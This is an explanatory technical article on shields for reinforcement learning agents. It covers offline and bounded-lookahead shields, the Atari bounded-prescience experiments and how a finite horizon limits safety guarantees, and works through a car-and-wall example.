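# Bounded-lookahead and on-the-fly shielding of reinforcement learning agents

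## What is a shield, and why look only a few steps ahead?

Reinforcement learning trains software to make decisions by trial and error. The software, called an agent, observes the current state of its surroundings, picks one of the available actions, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many rounds it learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every state. Agents trained this way have mastered Go, and engineers have tried the method in driving, manufacturing and healthcare. Where actions can do damage, an agent that learns by trying them will also try harmful ones. Penalties in the reward help, but they don't guarantee that the agent will avoid harmful actions, even once it is fully trained.

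A shield is a component that checks an agent's actions at runtime and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), in *Communications of the ACM*, reviews the work since then.

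To judge an action, a shield needs a model of what the action can lead to. This is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. The shield also needs a safety property, which states that something bad never happens, such as "The tank never overflows." Some safety properties involve memory. For "Once open, the valve stays open for at least three seconds," the modeller adds a timer to the state. With such additions, any safety property can be expressed as a set of unsafe states that the agent must never enter. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because no finite stretch of flight can prove it false.

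Shields come in two forms. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions for the current state, and the agent picks from the list. A post-shield checks the action the agent has picked, then passes it on to the environment if it is safe or substitutes another action if it is unsafe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert one form into the other. The choices that a post-shield leaves unchanged make up the list for a pre-shield, and a pre-shield becomes a post-shield once someone specifies what replaces a choice that is off the list.

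The difference between pre-shields and post-shields matters mostly in training. A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as extra input. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with an already trained agent, but it can make it unclear which action earned a reward, for example when the agent proposes to accelerate, the shield brakes instead, and a good reward follows. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the action that the shield executed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the agent's original proposal or giving it the same reward as the replacement. With either approach, the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

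### Safety as a game

The classical shield is offline, meaning that a program computes it for all states before the agent runs. The computation treats safety as a game against the environment. The agent picks an action, the environment picks any outcome the model allows, and the agent loses if play ever enters an unsafe state. The game ignores how likely each outcome is, so a gust of wind with a probability of one in a million counts as much as one that blows every day.

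The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The standard algorithm finds it by working out which states lie outside it. It starts with the unsafe states and adds every state where, whatever action the agent takes, the environment can respond with a move into the set. It repeats this step until a pass adds nothing new. The *Communications* review illustrates this with a delivery drone on a grid, where wind can push the drone off course. In the cell just west of a building, flying east hits the building and flying north lets the wind blow the drone into it, so the first pass adds that cell. Later passes add cells from which the environment needs two or three steps to force a collision.

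The states that the algorithm adds are dead ends. They are not yet violations, but the agent can no longer rule a violation out. (The review calls them "dangerous", and several other papers say "irrecoverable".)

Once the winning region is known, the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the region. Every state in the region has at least one such action, because otherwise the algorithm would have removed that state. Play therefore never leaves the region, and checking one step ahead is enough to keep the agent safe indefinitely. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is also as lenient as a safe shield can be, since it blocks an action only where, according to the model, the environment could then force a violation whatever the agent did.

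One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, the outflow may be zero, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and the level has to stay below 100. This 93-litre limit comes from planning ahead and is not written in the specification.

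All of this holds relative to the model. If the model omits a hazard or wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield offers no protection there.

### A car and a wall

A toy problem has the same structure and is small enough to solve by hand. A car is at distance d from a wall and has speed v. Both are whole numbers, and v always stays between 0 and 5. At each step the agent changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the car then moves towards the wall by its new speed. The car crashes if d falls below 0, but stopping at d = 0 is safe. The wall doesn't move and nothing is random, so the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state.

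Suppose the agent brakes fully from speed v. The speed changes before the car moves, so the car covers v − 1 in the first step, v − 2 in the second, and so on down to 0:

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = v(v − 1)/2

No other sequence of actions stops the car in less space, because its speed after k steps is at least v − k. The winning region is therefore the set of states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. Every other state with d ≥ 0 is a dead end.

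| Speed v | Distance covered under full braking | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1 | d = 0 |
| 3 | 3 | d = 0 to 2 |
| 4 | 6 | d = 0 to 5 |
| 5 | 10 | d = 0 to 9 |

That makes 20 dead ends. The backward algorithm finds 10 of them on its first pass. These are the states with d < v − 1, where the car crashes on the next step whatever the agent does. The next three passes add 6, 3 and 1, and the fifth adds none.

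The shield allows an action only if it keeps the car in the winning region. An action that sets the new speed to w takes the car to distance d − w, so the shield allows it if d − w ≥ w(w − 1)/2, that is, if d ≥ w(w + 1)/2. For a car at d = 12 with v = 4, braking to speed 3 requires a distance of at least 6, holding speed 4 requires 10, and accelerating to 5 requires 15. The shield therefore blocks acceleration and leaves the other two actions to the agent. Accelerating would put the car at d = 7 with speed 5, still unharmed, but even full braking from there would take the distance to 3, then 0, then −2.

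Papers in this literature often use cars as examples. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, show a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses a fast car on a slippery road, and divides all states into safe, irrecoverable and unsafe ones. The engineer specifies only the unsafe states. The other two sets follow from the dynamics but still have to be computed.

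### Where the offline computation fails

For the car, working them out takes one line of algebra. In general, it takes a program that visits every state. The running time is linear in the size of the game, but the game grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, study a line of cars that must keep between 0 and 200 metres apart, at speeds from −10 to 20 metres per second. If speeds are counted in steps of 2 and distances in whole metres, each additional car multiplies the number of states by about 3,200, so ten cars give more than 10³² states. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate small shield for each car, which cuts the computation from hours to seconds. This method requires a problem that can be split up this way, where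 each car's shield can rely on a guarantee about how the car behind will behave.

Another remedy is to leave out of the model anything that doesn't affect safety. In a game where each stretch of corridor gives a reward only once, a full model has to track which rewards remain, and each one doubles the number of states. Collisions don't depend on which rewards remain, so Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, dropped the rewards from their models of Pac-Man and of warehouse robots, which shrank the models by at least ten orders of magnitude. According to the *Communications* review, the best approaches can handle billions of states, which is still too few for many real applications. Everyday tools handle fewer. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a Python interface for Tempest,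 to their knowledge the only available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. Tempest lists states one by one, which they say restricts it to small state spaces.

Besides the problem of size, an offline shield enforces one fixed safety requirement, and requirements can change while the agent runs. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that discovers obstacles only when they come within range of its sensors. With n possible obstacles, preparing for every combination would require 2ⁿ shields, while computing a new shield at each discovery causes delays that could be fatal. They instead prepare one shield per basic requirement and combine the relevant ones as the robot runs. The preparation took a few minutes, and each adaptation took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up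 to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. However, the designer must be able to list all the basic requirements in advance.

Sometimes nobody has a model in the required form. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) points out that the rules of an Atari 2600 game exist only inside an emulator. The console's 128 bytes of memory alone allow 2¹⁰²⁴ settings, roughly 10³⁰⁸. Even with fewer settings, the backward algorithm would be hard to apply, because an emulator computes the state that follows from a given state and action but does not list the states that could have come before.

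### Looking forward from the present state

The agent will never reach most of those states, so a bounded-lookahead shield judges actions at runtime by examining only what can happen in the next H steps. H is called the horizon, and it includes the action being judged as its first step. Starting from the current state, the shield follows each action to its possible outcomes, follows further actions from there, and stops at depth H.

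This removes or at least eases all three difficulties. The shield only has to consider the states within reach, however many there are in total. The car has at most three actions per step, so a horizon of 4 involves at most 3⁴ = 81 sequences of actions, however long the road is. The shield can include a newly discovered obstacle in its next check. A simulator can serve as the model if the shield can save a state and return to it, as the Atari shield does.

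The method assumes that danger can be detected early enough to avoid it. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with their car, which never needs to plan further ahead than the time it takes to stop. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar assumption and run the computation between decisions. While a service robot drives down a corridor, their shield computes which turns at the far end are safe. They acknowledge three limits. They give no upper bound on the computing time, so the robot may reach the end of the corridor first and have to wait. The part of the model within the horizon can grow very large, for instance when many other agents move nearby. And the agent can still end up where every action carries a high risk, because the danger began beyond the horizon.

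A finite check therefore raises three questions that are settled in advance with an offline shield. The first is what looking H steps ahead guarantees about step H + 1. Corsi and colleagues state that the guarantee of such shields is valid only up to the horizon. The second is how much computation the check needs at each step, and whether it will finish before the agent has to act. The third is what happens to an agent that enters a dead end whose violation lies beyond the horizon.

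The car example illustrates the third. The car is again at d = 12 with speed 4, and its shield allows an action whenever some continuation avoids a crash for H = 3 steps. Accelerating and then braking fully gives distances of 7, 3 and 0, so the shield allows the car to accelerate. One step later, at d = 7 and speed 5, every path crashes within three steps, so the shield has no safe action to allow. A longer horizon would have prevented this, and so would checking that a backup policy, such as braking, could still stop the car.

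## How does bounded-lookahead shielding work, and what did it do for Atari agents?

The Atari shield, which Giacobbe and colleagues call a bounded-prescience shield, is a simple case because it does little besides look ahead. It has no backup policy, and it can predict the future exactly, since the emulator that runs the game also serves as the simulator. They tested it in the Arcade Learning Environment, a research platform on which software plays Atari 2600 games. They applied it as a post-shield to agents that were already trained.

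### Choosing an action

Before each move, the shield does the following:

1. It saves the state of the emulator.
2. It simulates H steps of play, taking the agent's preferred action at each step, and checks whether every state along the way is safe.
3. If they are all safe, it rewinds the emulator and plays the agent's preferred action.
4. If an unsafe state turns up, it rewinds and tries other ways to continue after the same first action, until it finds a safe path or has ruled them all out.
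5. If it has ruled them all out, it does the same for the agent's second choice of first action, then the third, and so on. It plays the first one that starts a safe path.
6. If no action starts a safe path, it plays the agent's original choice.

Step 5 works only if the agent ranks all its actions instead of outputting only one. The agents in this study do, because the last layer of their neural networks scores every action.

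Suppose the car from the previous section is at distance 7 from the wall with speed 3, the horizon is 3 moves, and the agent always prefers accelerating, then holding its speed, then braking. The shield first simulates accelerating twice, which takes the car to distance 3 and then into the wall. It goes back one step and tries holding speed 4, which also ends in a crash. Braking to speed 3 instead brings the car to distance 0, where all three actions lead to a crash. After 7 simulated moves, the shield has ruled out accelerating as the first action. It then tries holding speed first and, after another 12 moves, finds that holding, braking and holding again avoids a crash for all three moves, with distances of 4, 2 and 0. The car therefore holds its speed. The search took 19 simulated moves, compared with 39 for the full tree of three-step paths. Far from the wall, the agent's preferred plan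 would have passed the check in 3 moves.

In the three-page conference version of the paper, the shield picks the highest-ranked action whose continuations are *all* safe. This is much stricter than the rule in the full paper, which requires only one safe continuation. The stricter rule would reject even braking for the car at distance 7, because a car that brakes once and then accelerates twice still hits the wall. The poster on which Giacobbe and colleagues presented the work agrees with the full paper, since its shield steps in when the agent's action "unavoidably leads to unsafe state". The rest of this section follows the full paper.

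### What "bounded safe" means

A path is safe if every state on it is safe. If the game ends before H steps are over, the path stops there, and the end of the game counts as safe. Write P(s) for the set of all paths of H steps from state s, including those that end early in this way. A policy π is bounded safe with bound H if, in every state s, one of two conditions holds:

- some path in P(s) is safe and begins with the action π(s), or
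- no path in P(s) is safe.

The shielded agent meets this definition by construction. If a safe path exists, the shield plays an action that starts one, which satisfies the first condition. If none exists, the second condition holds whatever the action.

The second condition is needed because no policy could satisfy the first one in a state without safe paths. But it also means the guarantee gives no protection in a dead end whose violation lies within the horizon. With a horizon of 3, this applies to the previous section's car at distance 7 and speed 5, which had no safe action. The car reaches the wall on the third step at speed 2 if it brakes fully, and on the second step at speed 5 if it keeps its speed. Both choices are bounded safe, so the shield lets the agent pick the worse one. A dead end with a more distant violation also passes the test, because the agent can still put off the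 violation for H steps, so a safe path exists and the first condition holds.

A bounded-safe agent can therefore crash in every run. The definition rules out only actions that make a violation within H steps unavoidable when another action would have avoided it.

### The cost of a check

A shield that looks H moves ahead, with n actions available at each move, has up to nᴴ paths to search. The Atari joystick and its button allow 18 actions, so with H = 5 the shield may have to search 18⁵ = 1,889,568 paths before each move. With H = 10 there are about 3.6 trillion. Many games need fewer actions, and researchers can restrict an agent to the "minimal" set for each game, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the documentation of the Arcade Learning Environment. In *Freeway*, the player steers a bird across a busy road and can only move up, move down or wait, so H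 = 5 gives 3⁵ = 243 paths.

The search usually ends far sooner because unsafe states are fairly rare in these games. In most states the agent's own plan is safe, and checking it takes only H simulated steps. When the plan does fail, the shield stops simulating each path at its first violation. It also stores unsafe paths from one move to the next, which works because the game is deterministic. If a sequence of five actions leads to a violation on the last step, and the agent takes the first of the five, the remaining four still lead to that violation.

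None of this helps much when danger is close. To block an action, the shield has to rule out every continuation, and with 18 actions and H = 5, the agent's first choice alone has up to 18⁴ = 104,976 of them. The check is therefore slowest in the states where the shield has to intervene. This delay is harmless in an emulator, which can pause the game while the shield searches. Giacobbe and colleagues found that the computation required rose exponentially with H, and the scripts that accompany their code use horizons of at most 5.

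In *Theory and Applications of Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) consider the method too computationally demanding to use during training in most cases. An untrained agent would also make the search harder, since its plans would fail more often.

### How safe were the agents without a shield?

Before testing the shield, Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for 30 Atari games so they could check how often good agents behave unsafely. Many of the properties forbid losing a life. Others are specific to one game, such as not letting the gun overheat in *Assault* or not being hit by a car in *Freeway*.

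Each property needs a labelling function, a program that marks states as safe or unsafe. The researchers based these functions on the video frames, life counter, rewards and action history rather than the console's memory, whose bytes they found hard to interpret even for simple properties. The simplest functions mark a state as unsafe when the number of lives drops. A second kind uses the score. In *Boxing*, for example, a player who takes 100 hits is knocked out, and an agent loses points only when hit, so the function adds up the lost points and reports a violation at −100. The third kind uses the picture. Overheating in *Assault* has the same effect on lives and points as any other death, so the function has to check for pixels of a certain colour in a certain place. These functions took the most work and are the most prone to mistakes. The shield uses the same labelling functions to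 decide what to avoid, so any mistakes in them also affect the shield.

Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues use two labels for properties that ought to be easy. A property is "shallow" if they expected that looking fewer than 10 frames ahead would be enough to satisfy it. In their code repository, *bounded-prescience*, they give this label to not overheating in *Assault*, staying in bounds in the basketball game *Double Dunk* and not running out of fuel in *Gravitar*. A property is "minimal" if an agent has to satisfy it to reach even 10% of a human player's score. Examples are not losing the match in *Boxing* and not missing all the pins in *Bowling*.

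The games are deterministic once they have started, and so are the agents, so a given starting state always leads to the same game. The researchers created 30 starting states by letting the game run for varying numbers of steps without any input ("no-ops") before the agent took over. Playing all 30 games to the end covers everything the agent can do in this setup, so the result is exact rather than an estimate from a sample.

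The evaluation covered seven learning algorithms and 43 properties, for a total of 301 analyses of 30 games each. An agent counted as satisfying a property only if it never violated it in all 30 games. That happened in 72 of the 301 analyses, or 24%. The same 24 properties were violated under every algorithm, and only 4 were satisfied under all seven, which accounts for 28 of the 72 successes.

In most analyses, either nearly all of the 30 games were safe or nearly none were. Algorithms that earned more reward also tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69, but none reached a safety score of 50%. Some agents never lost a life in a game, which people find difficult, while others surprisingly violated shallow properties such as staying in bounds. Every agent violated the same shallow property. When the researchers looked at individual games, they often found that an agent had handled a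 dangerous situation well but failed in a simple one elsewhere.

The conference version reports a slightly different set of experiments, so its numbers don't always match those of the full paper.

| | Full paper | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | 43 | 42 |
| Games | 30 | 31 |
| Agents compared | 7 | 6 |
| Properties that every agent violated | 24 | 24 |
| Properties that every agent satisfied | 4 | 4 |
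| Minimal properties among those 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Meaning of "minimal" | needed for 10% of a human score | random play satisfies it more than half the time |

### What the shield changed

The full paper reports shielded results for two agents, both with a horizon of 5. One is DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The other is IQN (implicit quantile network), which estimates a distribution of possible rewards and had the highest number of safe games of all the algorithms before shielding. With the shield on, both agents satisfied all the shallow properties in all 30 games, without further training.

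The poster gives averages across agents for the four properties that count as shallow in the conference version, meaning that the problem begins only a few steps before the violation. Without the shield, the share of safe games was 5%, 20%, 40% and 86%. With it, all four rose to 100%.

The shield made no measurable difference for most other properties. DQN had no safe games on 26 of the 43 properties, with or without the shield, and IQN had none on 21. The conference version has similar results for its six agents. The shield raised the number of properties that every agent satisfied from 4 to 9, but the number that no agent satisfied fell only from 24 to 22. Besides the shallow properties, the shield prevented all remaining violations of a few that the researchers consider difficult, where the agent was already safe in most of its games.

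The full paper's conclusion that the shield improves safety "across all games" therefore overstates the result. DQN had at least one safe playthrough on only 17 properties, which cover at most 17 of the 30 games. Its safety score stayed at zero in the other 13 or more.

That score is strict, though, because a game counts as unsafe from its first violation. An agent that loses one life gets the same zero as one that loses five. The shield may have prevented many deaths in games that still count as failures, but the percentages don't measure this. The score is especially strict for games that end only when the last life is gone, since an agent that never loses a life has to keep playing until someone stops the game.

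A horizon of 5 steps also does little to enforce some of the properties on the list. One requires the agent to knock out its opponent in *Boxing* before the match ends, and another requires a strike in *Bowling*. Each is technically a safety property, because the labelling function can identify the moment of failure, but in practice it is a goal with a deadline. The shield can't detect a coming violation until the deadline is 5 steps away, and by then the match is usually decided.

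*Bowling* is also the researchers' own example of a horizon that is too short. An agent would have to look hundreds of frames ahead to avoid missing all the pins. While the ball is still far away, every action starts a path that is safe for 5 steps, so the shield allows any action. Once the miss is within 5 steps, there may be no action that prevents it, and the shield again plays the agent's choice. The shield can therefore go the whole throw without intervening, and the agent still counts as bounded safe throughout. Lengthening the horizon is impractical, because even with only two actions per step there are more than 10³⁰ paths of 100 steps. The shield did not fail this way in the experiments. According to the poster, the agents already satisfied this property in every game without it.

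Shielding raised the agents' scores only marginally on average. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest this may be why training had not removed the violations, since avoiding them adds little to the reward that the algorithm maximises.

### A perfect simulator and a predictable game

The experiments gave the shield a simulator that was an exact copy of the environment, so when it found that an action led to a crash in three steps, that finding was correct. Few agents outside video games have such a simulator. The results are therefore close to the best that a five-step search of this kind could achieve for these agents, and a shield with an imperfect simulator would probably do worse. Later work, such as *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), replaces the exact simulator with a model that the agent learns from experience.

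The method also relies on the game being deterministic. One safe path is then enough, because the agent can follow it exactly. The random wait at the start of each game doesn't interfere with this, since it ends before the shield makes its first decision.

Researchers often make Atari games less predictable in other ways. The most common is "sticky actions", where the emulator has a fixed chance at every frame, often 25%, of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. The Farama Foundation strongly encourages researchers to keep the platform's default level of randomness. Giacobbe and colleagues describe sticky actions but report results only for random starts, so their experiments don't show how the shield would perform with sticky actions.

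Finding a single safe path is much weaker evidence of safety when actions can stick. If a plan switches to a different action at each of its 5 steps, the emulator has only a 0.75⁵, or about 24%, chance of carrying it out as intended. A deviation isn't always harmful, and the shield can search again after each step, but by then there may be no safe path left.

Suppose the car is at distance 10 with speed 4, and its last action was to hold that speed. If it holds once more and then brakes fully, it passes through distances 6, 3 and 1 and stops at 0. The shield finds this path and allows the car to hold. Now suppose each action has a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. If the car holds and the agent then brakes at distance 6, there is a 25% chance that the car holds again. That puts it at distance 2 with speed 4, where even full braking ends in a crash. If the agent starts braking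 at distance 10 instead, the car crashes only if the first two attempts both fail, which has a 6.25% chance. The one-safe-path test approves both actions, even though holding is four times as risky as braking.

Requiring safety for every possible outcome, as an offline shield does, is too strict. The emulator could in theory repeat the last action at every step, so that the agent never regains control. This car would then hold speed 4 and hit the wall on the third step. With a horizon of 3 or more, a strict shield would therefore reject every action, including braking, which saves the car more than nine times out of ten.

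## What safety guarantee survives a finite horizon?

A check that covers H steps gives some guarantee about those steps. Whether it guarantees anything about step H + 1 depends on how much time can pass between a fatal mistake and the violation it causes. A sequence of nested sets makes this dependence precise, and each claim can be checked against the example of the car and the wall from the first section.

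### States that are safe for k steps

Let S_0 be the set of states that are not violations. For each k, let S_(k+1) be the set of states in S_0 that have at least one action whose possible successors all lie in S_k. From a state in S_k, the agent can avoid a violation for the next k steps, whatever the environment does. From any other state, the environment can force a violation within k steps.

Each set contains the next. S_1 lies inside S_0 by definition. An action that leads only into S_1 therefore leads only into S_0, so S_2 lies inside S_1, and the same argument repeats for every later set. The winning region W lies inside all of them, because an agent that can stay safe forever can also stay safe for k steps:

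S_0 ⊇ S_1 ⊇ S_2 ⊇ … ⊇ W

The backward algorithm in the first section produces the same sets, since S_k is what remains after k passes. For the car, the fourth pass is the last to remove anything, so S_4 = W. At speed 5, for example, the car needs a distance of at least 4 to be in S_1, 7 for S_2, 9 for S_3 and 10 for S_4.

A shield with horizon H allows an action if all its possible successors lie in S_(H−1). The index is H − 1 because the action takes the first of the H steps. The shield can search forward from each successor, so it doesn't need a list of the states in S_(H−1). In a deterministic system every action has a single successor, so the rule becomes the Atari shield's, which requires one safe path of H steps.

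### How a passed check can lead into a dead end

When the shield allows an action, H safe steps are possible from the current state, but only H − 1 are guaranteed from the next state, which lies in S_(H−1). The shield can allow another action there only if that action leads only into S_(H−1). The non-violating states with such an action are, by definition, the set S_H, which can be smaller than S_(H−1). If the agent lands in S_(H−1) but outside S_H, the shield has no action it can allow, even though it allowed the previous one.

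The shield then lacks recursive feasibility, the property that if it has a safe option now, it will have one at every later step. The term comes from model predictive control, which plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first and plans again.

The car in the first section entered this trap with H = 3 when it accelerated at d = 12 with speed 4. The same happens from d = 13, where accelerating and then braking fully gives distances of 8, 4, 1 and then −1.

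With H = 4, the shield blocks that acceleration but allows the same mistake one unit further back. From d = 14 with speed 4, accelerating and then braking gives distances of 9, 5, 2, 0 and −1. S_4 is already the winning region, so the shield allows some action in exactly the states from which the car can stay safe forever. But it tests the *next* state only against S_3, which still contains one dead end, at d = 9 with speed 5. With H = 5, it tests the next state against S_4, so the car may accelerate to speed 5 only if d ≥ 15, the same limit as the offline shield.

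With a shorter horizon, an agent can also pass several checks while already in a dead end. With H = 2, the car may accelerate at d = 14 and reach d = 9 with speed 5. It may then hold that speed, because moving to d = 4 and then braking to d = 0 counts as two safe steps. The shield runs out of safe actions only at d = 4, after letting the agent hold its speed for a step when it could have braked.

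The table shows the results for this car at each horizon. The third column is for a car that starts from a standstill and may take any actions the shield allows. The last column gives the worst crash speed if the car brakes fully from the moment it enters a dead end.

| Horizon H | Dead ends that pass the check | Starting distances from which the car can't enter a dead end | Highest crash speed under full braking |
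|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | up to 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | up to 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | up to 14 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | up to 23 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | any | no crash |

With H = 3, for example, a car parked at d = 15 can accelerate four times, reaching distances of 14, 12, 9 and 5. All four actions pass the check, but the car is then in a dead end with speed 4. A car parked at d = 14 doesn't have room to do this. Starting further from the wall is therefore more dangerous under a short horizon, because the agent has room to build up more speed than it can lose within the horizon.

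The last column shows how a finite check helps even when it doesn't prevent a violation. After any allowed action, the agent can still avoid a violation for another H − 1 steps. A longer horizon therefore gives an earlier warning, so the car crashes at a lower speed if the shield makes it brake. A shield that falls back on the agent's own choice, as the Atari shield does, may let the car keep its speed.

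*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties of a state. A state is "initially feasible" if some policy passes the finite check from it. It is "endlessly feasible" if every choice that passes the check, now and at each later step, leads to a state where the agent can pass again. Under H = 3, a car parked at d = 15 is initially feasible but not endlessly feasible.

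When a check is no stricter than the real safety requirement, as in plain lookahead, lengthening it provably never enlarges the set of initially feasible states or shrinks the set of endlessly feasible ones, and the winning region always lies between the two sets. So a longer horizon never makes plain lookahead less safe, though large gaps may remain even when it improves safety.

Yang and colleagues also tested this on a simulated car approaching a fixed obstacle. The car could brake at up to 10 metres per second squared and chose an action every 0.1 seconds. Its controller looked for the plan that avoided a collision for the next n steps with the least braking effort. With small n, some cars crashed although they had started inside the winning region. In one run with n = 5, the controller was braking as hard as possible by step 4, but the crash was already unavoidable. With n = 10, the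 initially feasible states and the endlessly feasible states both almost coincided with the winning region. Ten steps last one second, which is long enough to stop from 10 metres per second.

The controller in this experiment had an incentive to brake late, so it braked as late as the short check allowed. A reinforcement learning agent that earns more reward by driving fast has a similar incentive, so it may not avoid the few dead ends that a shield fails to detect.

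### When a finite check is exact

If S_(H−1) = W, the shield allows exactly those actions whose possible successors all lie in the winning region W, just as the offline shield does. An agent that starts in W therefore stays there forever, even though the shield checks only H steps ahead.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A shield that accepts some dead ends is still safe if the agent can't reach them from where it starts, as with the car parked at d = 14 under H = 3. But relying on this requires knowing which states are reachable, and the result may not hold from a different starting point.

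In a finite system, some horizon always meets the condition. If two consecutive sets are equal, S_(k+1) = S_k, then every state in S_k has an action that leads only into S_k. The agent can therefore remain in S_k forever, so S_k = W. Until then, each set leaves out at least one more dead end than the set before it. If the system has n dead ends, the sequence must reach W by S_n, and a horizon of n + 1 is enough.

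A more direct argument works when the system is deterministic. An agent in a dead end can't visit the same state twice before it reaches a violation. If it did, it could repeat the loop forever, and the state it started in would not have been a dead end. It must therefore run out of new states and reach a violation after at most n steps.

This proof alone gives no useful horizon, because bounded lookahead is meant for systems with too many states to count. The horizon actually needed may be far shorter than the proof's bound. If the car's top speed is 10 instead of 5, the number of dead ends rises from 20 to 165, but the horizon needed rises only from 5 to 10. The horizon needed can also be as long as the bound. For example, if an unstoppable countdown ends in a violation and its timer is a 40-bit number, the agent can be more than 10¹² steps from the end, and only a check of that length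 would detect the violation.

If the number of states is small enough, a program can instead run the whole sequence in advance, which makes a one-step check against W exact. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) does this for a simulated aircraft with limits on heating, pressure, load and speed. The program divides the flight conditions into roughly 10,000 cells and removes the dead ends pass by pass. But it tests each action from only one representative point per cell, so the proof holds for the grid and not for every condition the aircraft could be in.

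### The detection horizon

The detection horizon H* is the largest number of steps an agent can take to reach a violation from any dead end, counting the step on which the violation occurs. Equivalently, it is the smallest k for which S_k = W. For the car, H* = 4, because a car at d = 9 with speed 5 can brake through distances 5, 2 and 0 before it crashes on the fourth step, and no other dead end allows a longer delay. An exact shield needs H ≥ H* + 1, because it must also look ahead through the action that would enter the dead end.

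*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) pairs the Atari shield's bounded safety with a definition with no time limit, under which a violation is inevitable if *every* path eventually leads to one. If the horizon is at least H* + 1, a bounded-safe agent that starts in the winning region never makes a violation inevitable.

When states vary continuously, H* may not exist. Suppose a robot balances a stick, and x measures how far the stick leans. At every step the lean doubles, and the robot can then change x by up to 1 in either direction. The stick falls once x exceeds 2. At x = 1 the robot can hold the stick there forever, because 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. Any excess over 1 doubles with each step, even if the robot corrects as hard as it can, so the stick falls on the tenth step from x = 1.001 and on the twentieth from x = 1.000001. Starting closer to 1 delays the fall without limit, so no finite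 horizon detects every dead end, but each extra step of lookahead halves the range of bad states that the check misses.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) assumes a fixed upper limit on the time to failure from any dead end in a continuous-time system. This is incompatible with Lipschitz dynamics, a standard assumption that limits how quickly nearby states can move apart. In a common model of two-legged walking, for instance, a robot that is certain to fall can take arbitrarily many steps first. The paper considers this an error of the model near the edge of the safe region, where real robots fall much sooner, and argues that a time limit describes actual failures better.

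Assuming a short detection horizon H* is reasonable for a falling robot, but a shield searches a model of the robot. If that model contains arbitrarily slow failures, the shield's finite checks will miss some of them, even if the real robot has a short detection horizon. Dividing the states into a finite grid guarantees that H* exists, as Massiani and colleagues note for their satellite simulation, but H* may still be large.

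### From the detection horizon to a penalty

Thomas and colleagues' central assumption is that H* is finite. They penalize the agent for violations during training instead of using a shield, and ask how large the penalty must be for the best policy to avoid every dead end.

In their setup, every ordinary step earns a reward between r_min and r_max. An agent that commits a violation stays in that state forever and receives −C at each step. Later rewards count for less, so that a reward t steps in the future has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If the environment is deterministic, they conclude that a safe action always has a higher value than an unsafe one when

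C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^(H*) − r_max

The proof compares the best case after an unsafe action with the worst case after a safe one:

1. Suppose that after an unsafe action the agent can collect at most N ordinary rewards before the violation. Even if each is r_max, the total discounted reward is at most (r_max(1 − γᴺ) − Cγᴺ)/(1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever. Even if it earns only r_min at each step, the total is r_min/(1 − γ).
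3. The second total exceeds the first if r_max(1 − γᴺ) − Cγᴺ < r_min. Solving for C gives C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴺ − r_max.

Thomas and colleagues set N = H*, which is one too few under their own definition. H* counts steps from the dead end, but the agent also earns a reward for the action that takes it there. For the car at d = 14 with speed 4, H* = 4, but the car takes five actions before the penalty starts: the acceleration and four steps of braking. The exponent should therefore be H* + 1. Massiani and colleagues, who derive a similar threshold for a single penalty at the moment of failure, account for that first action separately.

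The correction makes little difference when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and H* = 10, the minimum penalty per step rises from 0.106 to 0.117. The detection horizon matters much more because the minimum penalty grows exponentially with it, reaching about 23,000 per step at H* = 1,000. An agent that can postpone an unavoidable failure needs a harsher penalty because it collects more rewards first and discounts the failure more heavily.

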